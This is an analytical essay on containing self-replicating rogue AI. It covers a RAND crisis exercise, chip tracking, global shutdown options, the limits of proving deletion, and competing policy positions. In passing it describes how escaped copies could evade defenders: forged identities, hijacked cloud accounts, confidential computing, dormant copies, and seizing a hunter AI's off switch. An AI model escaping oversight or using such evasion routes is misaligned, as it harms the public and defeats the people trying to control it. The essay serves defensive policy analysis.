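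RAND studied the political side of this in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). It ran the exercise four times from spring 2025, with different players each time. About a third of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 of them played the senior officials who advise the president in a national security crisis.

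The first half began with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, which took place a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

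The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The players saw these responses as incompatible, since it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

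The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could shut down particular systems at short notice, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. In two of the sessions they discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy devices that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the response.

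The exercise is weak evidence of what a government would do, because it shows only what 50 people said in an invented crisis. It also made attribution easier than it might be in reality, because the organisers identified the culprit for the players after a week. If the number of copies doubled every 1.6 days, it would grow about 20-fold during a week spent arguing over the culprit. There may also be no single culprit, for instance if a state released the system deliberately and then lost control of it.

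### Cutting off the machines

The few companies that own most of the world's AI chips are in the best position to shut down copies of a large model. They can end a customer's rental within minutes, once they have distinguished an escaped copy from a business running an open-weight model.

Customer checks would make it harder for a copy to rent chips. If cloud companies asked for proof of identity before renting out a server with eight AI chips, the copy would have to forge or steal an identity, or pay a person to pose as the customer. All of these leave evidence, and police can question a person. The checks would be less effective against a copy that hijacked a real company's account. A copy could also rent a server with confidential computing, which would hide it from its host just as it hides a developer's weights from thieves. The host would still know who was paying and how much computing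 power they used.

Chip tracking targets machines outside the big cloud companies. The simplest form is a register of who bought each chip, which becomes less accurate as owners resell or smuggle chips. In a stricter version, each chip proves roughly where it is by answering signed messages from servers at known locations. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Barnett proposes that new chips should work only while they can confirm their location. Inspectors would then know where to look for a chip, but not what it was running.

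Such measures could succeed without reaching every machine. In the growth model, R equals b multiplied by the average time that a copy survives. If copies double once a month, defenders can hold their number steady by keeping the average survival time to about 43 days. Suppose nine in ten copies run at cloud companies that find them after a week on average, while the tenth runs on hidden hardware and lasts a year. The average is then:

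0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 365 ≈ 43 days

So the number of copies would stay roughly level even though a tenth of them were very hard to find. If defenders never found the hidden copies, the population would double about every eight and a half months instead of every month.

These measures do little against a model small enough to run on household devices. A hacked television box isn't rented from a cloud company that could end the contract, and it has no AI chip for a government to register. Checking the buyer's identity doesn't help, because the buyer is the victim. To clean up a network the size of Kimwolf, defenders would have to reach some 2 million devices through internet providers and manufacturers. The persistence of Mozi suggests that new infections would replace many of those they removed.

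Defenders' main advantage against an AI system that has already spread is that its copies are weak and fragile. If a copy is spread over 15 machines, each with a 5% chance of going offline on a given day, it loses at least one machine on more than half of all days.

### Three extreme measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what a government might do in the worst case. Vermeer, a RAND researcher who also worked on the exercise, assumes an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and may be able to function without human maintainers. He considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

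The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead detonated far above the ground produces a burst of radiation that induces high voltages in wires. At peak strength, even a one-centimetre wire can pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small electronic components. But each warhead produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150.

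Vermeer doubts that the pulses would reliably destroy the right machines. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar shielding. Power grids are more vulnerable, so the attack might cripple the electricity and communications people need to fight the AI while leaving some of its hardware intact. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option. If the authorities know which data centres to target, he thinks it would be better to cut the power to those data centres.

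A global internet shutdown would try to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three methods.

| Method | What it would take | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that tell networks where to send traffic | Control of nearly all the largest carriers, most of them probably outside the United States | A capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks |
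| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them American | Stored records keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses |
| Disconnect internet exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links and satellites would still carry traffic |

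Vermeer judges the second method the most practical. Vermeer also judges the third infeasible on a global scale, although disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Any effective shutdown would also seriously harm banking, public safety and the systems that control essential infrastructure. It would contain the AI without eradicating it, and people would have to organise the rest of the clean-up without the internet. In the growth model, a shutdown lowers b but may also lower d. A shutdown would hinder large models most, because copying a terabyte of weights takes far more bandwidth than copying an agent's text files.

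The third measure is to send specialised AI against the rogue system. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. Both would cause less physical damage than the other measures, but they would take over other people's computers and might escape their makers' control. A built-in off switch would reduce that danger, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

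Welchia, a worm released in 2003, is a small precedent for a hunter/killer AI. It removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install the missing Windows patch, but its own traffic clogged many networks. A hunter/killer AI would face a harder opponent than Blaster, because a rogue AI could adapt, and the restrictions that kept the hunter/killer AI under human control might also make it less effective. Its main advantage would be computing power, since a government could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have only what it could steal or rent. Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two measures, but still highly speculative.

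He concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against the most dangerous AI systems once they have spread worldwide. The paper is a preliminary survey, without experiments or simulations. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating a network or switching off a data centre, which would do much to stop an AI that still depended on rented chips.

### Deleting every copy

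Deletion is hard to prove even when a model has never left its developer. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved snapshots called checkpoints. A developer that saved a checkpoint every six hours during a 54-day training run and kept them all would have 216. Those from near the end would be almost as capable as the finished model, but a search for files identical to the final weights would miss them.

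Barnett argues that even tamper-proof records of the whole process would not rule out a surviving copy of the weights, because someone might have reconstructed them by measuring a chip's power use or other physical signals. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. He would therefore monitor the developer's use of its chips after any dangerous model appeared, though he concedes that the weights might have leaked before the monitoring began.

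This is a strong reason to call deletion unverifiable, but deletion may still work. The argument is also weaker for a government checking its own laboratory than for one that must convince a suspicious rival. Encryption could help in either case. If a developer encrypted every checkpoint, destroying the key would make them all useless at once. But a key can be as short as 32 bytes, so proving that nobody kept a copy of it is no easier than proving that nobody kept a copy of the checkpoints.

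Defenders also do not know how many escaped copies there are or where to look. If they have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding all n copies is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 copies, this is about 37%. For 1,000 copies, it is about 1 in 23,000, and ten copies survive on average. To have a 95% chance of finding all 1,000, defenders would need to reduce their chance of missing each copy to about 1 in 20,000.

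If a second search were independent of the first, each copy would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping both, and the chance of finding all 1,000 would rise to about 90%. But whatever hid a copy from the first search will often hide it from the second. The copy might be on a disconnected drive, or in a country that refuses to let inspectors in. Repeating the same search finds few such copies, so defenders would need different methods and more cooperation.

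### Confirming that it has gone

Defenders could estimate how many copies they had missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search independently. One finds 400 copies, the other finds 300, and 240 copies are on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's copies, so it probably found about 60% of all copies, which puts the total at about 500. Together the teams found 460, leaving about 40. But if both teams tend to find the same easy-to-find copies, this estimate is too low, and it leaves out copies that neither team could have found.

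If defenders waited and detected nothing, they could become fairly confident that no copies were running, because running copies use electricity, send traffic and usually have to get money or hardware from somewhere. A running copy that left a detectable trace once a month on average would have only about a 5% chance of going unnoticed for three months. But a dormant copy on a disk leaves no such traces, so waiting could never confirm that every copy was gone.

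### When suppression would be enough

If nobody can confirm eradication, people may have to settle for suppression, which means keeping R below 1. Each time somebody restarts a stored copy, it starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − R) copies before dying out. The average is 2 copies if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. At an R of 0.5, one restart a month would produce about 24 copies a year.

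Whether it is acceptable to leave a few copies running depends on what a single copy can do. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With ten thousand copies, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 63%, and cutting the number of copies to ten would reduce it to 0.1%. But if each copy had a 10% chance, the risk from ten copies would still be about 65% a year. Reducing the number of copies could be enough for a system that commits fraud or breaks into ordinary companies, because the damage grows with the number of copies. It would not be enough for a system that could design a pandemic virus and get somebody to make it, because that system would need to succeed only once.

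Defenders can also reduce the harm that each surviving copy can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, so people might be able to protect important infrastructure against it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such protection would also work against criminals and hostile states using AI. The protection would also make the number of surviving copies matter less. But physical limits alone give little assurance, since an AI can obey all of them and still find an unpatched flaw in a hospital's computers.

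Defenders would have to keep suppressing the system for as long as any stored copy remained usable, which could be a very long time. The Morris worm became harmless when the computers it could infect disappeared, but an AI model's weights can be moved to new hardware, and better chips make an old model easier to run. However, defenders would by then have newer AI systems to use against an old copy, and fewer machines would be vulnerable if defenders had kept patching them.

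## Planning when nobody knows whether containment will hold

Governments and AI companies have to decide how much to spend on containment before anyone knows whether it can work. If containing a future system is impossible, most of that money is wasted, and people would do better to avoid building the system or prepare for life with it. If containment is only hard, effort makes success more likely, and containment may be the best use of the money. Planners can count infeasible containment as impossible, since a method that nobody will ever pay for doesn't help.

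### The value of trying

The expected benefit of an effort to contain a system is:

expected benefit = (1 − chance that containment is impossible) × (rise in the chance of success that the effort buys) × (loss averted)

The numbers in this example and all the later ones are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose there is an 80% chance that containment is impossible. If it is only hard, it succeeds 20% of the time with ordinary precautions and 60% of the time with a serious effort. The expected benefit of the effort is then:

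(1 − 0.8) × (0.6 − 0.2) × loss = 8% of the loss

The effort raises the overall chance of containment only from 4% to 12%. If an escape would do $1 trillion of damage, that increase is worth up to $80 billion, even though containment would still probably fail.

| Chance that containment is impossible (illustrative) | Expected benefit, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |
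| 99% | 0.4% |

A containment effort that costs 1% of the loss it is meant to prevent is worth making unless the chance that containment is impossible is above 97.5%. Giving up therefore makes sense only if we are almost certain that containment is impossible, and neither the computability proofs nor the history of computer worms justifies that much certainty.

The benefit also depends on how much difference effort makes. If containment were certainly possible and already worked 95% of the time, even a perfect effort could add only 5 percentage points, so it would be worth at most 5% of the loss. In these examples, effort is worth more when containment is probably impossible, but hard to achieve if it is possible, than when containment is easy.

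The formula undervalues containment in one respect, because an effort that eventually fails may still delay an escape by months, giving defenders time to repair software. But it also leaves out other uses for the money. Suppose spending the same sum on backup systems for hospitals and power grids would cut the damage from any escape by 10%. That would avert 9.6% of the loss, slightly more than the containment effort, and would help whether or not containment is possible. Containment would be the better choice only if the chance that it is impossible were below about 76%.

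### Can anyone supply the numbers?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a well-founded probability requires either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that neither exists for AI risk. Forecasters' estimates therefore differ by orders of magnitude. The downsides of restricting AI are just as uncertain, and one of them, limiting people's freedom for reasons they can reasonably reject, is hard to quantify at all.

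They are right that nobody should set a budget by the 8% figure, but the formula is useful even with very rough numbers because it shows how confident a pessimist would have to be. Refusing to calculate doesn't avoid the judgement, because a government that spends nothing on containment is acting as though the expected benefit is less than the cost.

The size of the loss may be easier to estimate than the odds. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can estimate the damage a bomb would do to a city block far better than it can predict when one will go off. The exercise would therefore help estimate the last term of the formula more than the first.

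Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish uncertainty that further observation can resolve from uncertainty that it can't. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. Further measurements resolved the question, because the asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't. Observation can't settle a forecast of nuclear war now, because the forecast depends on events that have not happened yet.

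Research could partly answer whether a certain kind of containment is possible, because that question is more like the one about the asteroid. Suppose the containment effort in the first example costs 5% of the loss, which leaves a net benefit of 3%. If a perfect test could first show whether containment was possible, people would pay for the effort only in the 20% of cases where it was. The net benefit would then be 0.2 × (40% − 5%), or 7% of the loss. The test would therefore be worth up to 4% of the loss, more than the 3% the effort is worth without it.

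### Failures accumulate

Containment has to work for every dangerous system for as long as that system exists. Suppose there are 20 of them, each with a 1% chance of escaping in any given year. The chance that none escapes in ten years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one escape is about 87%. To keep that below 10%, operators would have to reduce each system's yearly risk to about 1 in 1,900.

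Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says that a system that keeps improving itself would need containing "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. If the yearly risk of escape stays constant, an escape eventually becomes almost certain. But if 20 systems each start with a 1% yearly risk that halves every year, the chance that any of them ever escapes is about 33%. Operators can therefore run systems for a long time at a tolerable total risk, provided they improve containment faster than the systems learn to defeat it.

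The 87% figure assumes that the systems fail independently. If all 20 rely on the same security product, and that product has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of a failure within ten years is just under 10%, but that failure could let all 20 escape at once. Using different products reduces the chance that all 20 escape together, but makes it more likely that at least one system will escape.

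Planners also have reason to expect accidents that nobody foresees. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson 2026), applies Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that in a complex system, small failures combine in ways its designers did not anticipate. If the parts are also tightly coupled, a problem spreads before anyone understands it, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse, because companies are adding fast and unpredictable software to systems that were already complex. Perrow's argument concerns whole classes of technology over many years and does not give a failure rate for any particular container.

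Accumulation matters most for a loss that can happen only once. Suppose five laboratories each have a dangerous system, and each system is as hard to contain as the one in the first example. If every escape does separate damage, containment effort still averts 8% of the damage from each. But if a single escape causes the whole loss, all five containers have to hold. Even with a serious effort, the chance of this is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, if containment is possible at all. Effort at all five laboratories then averts about 1.5% of the loss instead of 8%. In that case, having fewer dangerous systems would help more than building better containers.

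### False confidence

People who trust a container may put something more dangerous in it. In the first example, a serious effort reduces the chance that containment fails from 96% to 88%. Suppose each failure causes the same loss, and the improvement persuades developers to increase the number of dangerous systems they build by 10%. The expected loss then rises slightly, because 1.1 × 88% is 96.8%, compared with 96% before. An increase of about 9% would be enough to cancel the benefit of the effort.

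A large improvement in containment can outweigh a large increase in the number of systems. If containment were certainly possible and effort raised its success rate from 20% to 99%, developers would have to build 80 times as many systems before people were worse off. The danger is greatest when containment has improved a little but its users believe it has improved a lot. In the test incidents of 2026, experienced people wrongly believed for months that an environment was isolated, which suggests that this kind of mistake is easy to make.

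In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about whole societies. A country that relies on keeping powerful AI in a few hands may neglect its other defences. A single technical advance that makes models much cheaper to train could then cause widespread damage, which they compare to a dam breaking.

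Pessimism can also encourage recklessness, because a developer who thinks dangerous systems will get out whatever anyone does may see no reason to hold back. To guard against both mistakes, a developer can assume containment will fail when deciding whether to build a system, and then contain it anyway. This is difficult for a company, because the container is usually part of its case to regulators and investors that the system is safe.

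### Irreversible choices

An escape may be impossible to undo, while a decision to wait can usually be changed later. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied choices of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. People who build on a wilderness can't restore it if they later learn that it was precious, but if they leave it alone and learn that it wasn't, they can still build. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out this difference when it treats the decision as now or never.

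The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and people have a chance to learn more before acting.

Suppose a laboratory can train a new system now or wait a year. Training it now would bring benefits of 100 if people can contain it and do damage of 300 if they can't, and there is a 20% chance that they can't. Waiting reduces the benefits to 90, but research during that year might show whether containment will work.

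| Choice (illustrative) | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Train now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then train | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, and train only if containment works | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |

Training now is worth 20, which is better than not training, but waiting is worth 72 if the research succeeds. If nobody did any research, waiting would waste a year and be worth only 12, so the information is worth 60. Even if the research identified only half of the cases in which containment would fail, and never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.1 × 300, or 42.

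Waiting can also close off options. A rival may train the same system in the meantime, and the techniques needed to build it keep getting cheaper. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how easily people could reverse each one.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing an AI that can survive without people |
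| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; chip-making in many more places; training spread over many small sites; society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | Monitoring that somebody has learned to evade; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections |

Option value is therefore a reason to act early when doing so is cheap and keeps a choice open. For example, installing a location tracker in a chip at the factory costs far less than looking for the chip after it has been resold twice.

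### Do not build what nobody could recall

Barnett draws the most restrictive conclusion from the difficulty of containment. Since nobody can verify that a trained model has been deleted, he wants governments to be able to stop dangerous models from being trained. His broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could do catastrophic harm themselves, substantially help to develop such models, or be modified to do either.

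His proposals are meant to keep a halt possible, though he does not ask for one today, and he considers their present cost relatively small. They include locating AI chips, keeping chip-making concentrated in a few places, and requiring developers to report on their models' abilities. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres, where inspectors could later monitor its use.

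Barnett finds no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until somebody trains it. People may recognise a threshold only after crossing it, so he recommends acting early rather than waiting until the danger is closer.

The best objection to such a regime is that nobody could enforce it for long. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a state. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of computers, with increasingly draconian powers. Barnett partly agrees. He writes that monitoring computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model, and he would restrict some AI research to prevent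 that. A limit on research would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors would have to interview researchers instead of counting chips.

Barnett responds to doubts about inspections by citing the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept such checks on AI today, but thinks they might if they saw no other way to avoid a catastrophe. The treaties show that rivals can agree to inspections, but they are weaker evidence that AI inspectors would find what they were looking for, since a missile is harder to hide than a small cluster of chips.

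The lack of visible thresholds is also a problem for his own policy, because a government that doesn't know how close the danger is can't easily tell when it has done enough or when it could safely relax.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports a milder proposal from OpenAI's leaders. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase, which would let development continue in stages. Like Barnett's proposal, this one puts safety measures before the system that needs them, and it has the same problem, because somebody has to decide where to set each limit.

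### Rely on resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor start from much the same premise, that powerful AI is hard to keep in a few hands, but reach almost the opposite conclusion. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and think most of the danger comes from people who use it for their own ends. They argue that if restricting its spread will fail anyway, society should prepare to withstand the harm. They call this resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm.

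They make three main arguments against restriction, which they call nonproliferation. First, it gains little time, because according to their 2026 essay the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. Second, it creates single points of failure, because if most companies depend on the same few models, a flaw in one affects everybody. Worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in much the same way. Third, enforcement would tend to expand from rules on chips to rules on publishing models and then to rules on research.

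Kapoor and Narayanan support the argument with the history of computer security. People defended themselves against worms by paying researchers to report flaws, improving operating systems and distributing patches faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find software flaws far more quickly than a person can. Defenders gained from these programs because they could test their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders could. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

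This history is less favourable than they suggest. Resilience worked well enough for society to carry on, but owners were slow to install the patches for Slammer and Conficker, and neither worm could find new flaws.

They also overstate the contrast with nuclear weapons when they say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a bottleneck for training and running large models. The better argument is that controlling chips does far more damage to ordinary business than controlling highly enriched uranium, which has few legitimate users compared with the millions who use chips.

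Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise the best objection to relying on resilience. They sort measures for resilience into four groups and describe three as "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth group includes publishing models openly and encouraging competition, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. But a published model can't be recalled, so a government that changes its mind can stop only future releases.

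Resilience also only helps if somebody is left to recover. Jackson argues that countries which handle AI accidents well could overtake those that developed the technology first, because they would keep more of its benefits. This gives a competitive government a good reason to invest in resilience, even if it has no sympathy for AI safety. However, Jackson limits the argument to futures between abundance and catastrophe, so it is little help in deciding what to do if one escape could end the competition.

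Resilience may also come too late. Kapoor and Narayanan think that governments neglect it because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than people can protect that infrastructure against the risks. If that continues, a policy that relies on resilience will provide little protection.

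In the latest version of the position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) leave more room for other measures. They favour a broad range of defences centred on resilience and accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they still expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

### Invest in containment although it looks unlikely

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued for containment in *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar. He uses the word more broadly than most writers on AI safety, to mean the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a whole technology. The history he describes is discouraging, because people want what new technologies offer, useful ones spread, and nobody can uninvent them. He concludes that containment is probably not possible, but that it must be, because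 he does not think humanity can flourish without it.

The second half of that conclusion states a need for containment, which is not evidence that containment can work. The formula justifies the same policy better, because it can favour a large investment in something that will probably fail. Suleyman's argument requires only a modest chance that containment is possible and a great deal to lose.

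He is more specific about what to do than about how likely containment is to succeed. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the book sets out ten steps, beginning with an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety and continuing with audits to check that safety measures work. He expects the steps to succeed only in combination and regards containment as work that never ends.

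He has since been developing advanced AI at Microsoft. Cloud Wars quotes him as saying that creating "provable, robust containment and alignment" alongside superintelligence is the urgent challenge of the century. But he also admitted, in a piece published by Microsoft AI, that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would contain and align such systems forever.

The best objection to this policy is that it may create false confidence. A company that invests heavily in containment has a reason to keep building the systems that need it, and the public may take the investment to mean the problem is under control. Suleyman has an answer in principle. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, he says that Microsoft will stop developing any system that might "run away from us", and that containment and alignment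 are prerequisites for releasing superintelligent tools. If Microsoft keeps to this, its containment work would restrain development. But Microsoft would judge for itself whether it had met the condition, and its promise does not bind its competitors.

When the stakes are large, the formula can also justify too many projects. If the loss is big enough, it appears to support any project with a tiny chance of preventing it, including many that compete for the same money. An investor in containment therefore has to show that a particular effort meaningfully raises the chance of success. A working prototype or a failed break-in attempt would be better evidence of that than the size of the danger.

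### Harden systems and prepare for replicators to stay

After its October 2026 study of AI on household devices, Anthropic advised people to harden their systems against AI that copies itself, "but also prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). In effect, the company is recommending suppression rather than eradication for small open-weight models, since, as Nolan notes, no company controls where they run.

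Hardening can greatly reduce the number of copies even if some devices stay vulnerable. In the earlier model of worms that run out of targets, suppose that each copy would set up an average of four new ones before somebody removed it (R = 4). The copies would spread until they occupied 75% of vulnerable devices. If manufacturers secured half of the vulnerable devices, R would fall to 2 and the copies would settle at 25% of the original number of vulnerable devices. If manufacturers secured three-quarters, R would fall to 1 and the copies would gradually disappear. In general, eliminating the copies requires securing at least 1 − 1/R of vulnerable devices, where R is the value before hardening. The same formula gives the share of a population that needs a fully effective vaccine to stop a disease.

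According to Nolan, Kurtzer, the software executive who criticised the study, told its supporters to "stop confusing speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities." If he is right, governments may spend money on a threat that never appears. But this is a fairly weak objection to hardening, because the botnets that an AI might copy already harm people. A television box with a proper login is harder for a criminal to capture, whether or not the criminal uses AI.

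The second half of the advice is a more serious problem, because people can live with replicators only if each one does limited harm. Today's small models seem weak enough for that, and even millions of captured devices would supply little computing power. But if small models keep improving, the copies on those devices could replace themselves with better ones, and a tolerated population might become dangerous. Announcing in advance that replicators are "here to stay" is also awkward, because device makers may take it as a reason not to bother securing their devices.

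### Which beliefs favour which policy

The four policies are based on different assumptions about what people can enforce, how bad one failure would be, and what drawbacks each remedy has. They differ less on how easily software copies itself.

| Policy | Odds that favour it | Severity that favours it | Costs that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build what nobody could recall | Containment would probably fail, but states could enforce limits on training | One escape could do irreparable damage | The benefits lost by not building are small compared with that damage |
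| Rely on resilience | Limits on training and release would fail within months | Society could absorb the damage and recover | Protecting society costs less than enforcing limits |
| Invest in containment | Success is unlikely, but effort raises its chance substantially | The loss is very large | The effort is cheap compared with the loss, and does not lead people to build more dangerous systems |
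| Harden and prepare | Small models will spread, and nobody will remove every copy | Each copy does limited harm | Securing devices is cheap and also stops ordinary attacks |

The severity of an escape probably matters most. In the first example, 96% of the loss remains if people take only ordinary precautions. If people agreed not to build the system, and the agreement had a 50% chance of holding, it would avert half of that, or 48% of the loss, six times as much as the containment effort would. But people would also lose the system's benefits. If those benefits were worth $2 trillion and an escape would do $1 trillion of damage, the agreement would do more harm than good whatever its chance of holding. An agreement with a 10% chance of holding might still be worth a great deal if an escape could kill most of humanity.

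The right policy also differs from one system to another. A government could reasonably follow Anthropic's suggestion for a small model that commits credit-card fraud, and Barnett's for a future model that could design a pandemic. Suleyman's policy suits a system that already exists, since it is too late to decide not to build it. Resilience is useful in all three cases, but it can hardly be the only defence against the pandemic model.

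The main disagreement is over whether to publish capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that wide availability helps defenders and prevents a few companies from gathering too much power, while Barnett argues that releasing a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse. Compromise does not help much, because a model published even once is public. Keeping the option to publish later is a reason to hold back a model while its dangers are unclear, but only if somebody uses the delay to study the model or repair what it could attack.

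### Measures that suit all four

A planner who can't decide among the four positions can start with measures that none of them gives a reason to oppose. Several of these measures already appear in more than one plan. Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Barnett also asks for whistleblower protection and for mandatory reports of incidents and AI abilities. Barnett suggests outside audits as well, which Suleyman also supports.

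Better protection for hospitals, power grids and household devices has similarly broad support, because it serves both resilience and containment. Defences against biological attack, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, would be worth having even if no AI system ever escaped.

Research on whether containment works would also help everyone. If a test showed that one kind of container fails, it would strengthen the case against building the system that container was meant to hold, and save others the money they would have spent on the container. If the container survived, that would not settle whether it works, but it would be a reason for more investment. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right and to fund joint studies by researchers who disagree.

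Renting out computing power is a less obvious policy that both sides could support. Barnett prefers it to selling chips because the hardware stays where inspectors can find it. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available to defenders, and a hospital or a small software company can use it through a cloud service without owning a chip. They would still worry about the power of the few companies that own the data centres, so the arrangement would need rules on fair access.

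In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete steps from the US federal government on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, even though people on both sides of the debate supported these measures. But California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on reporting.
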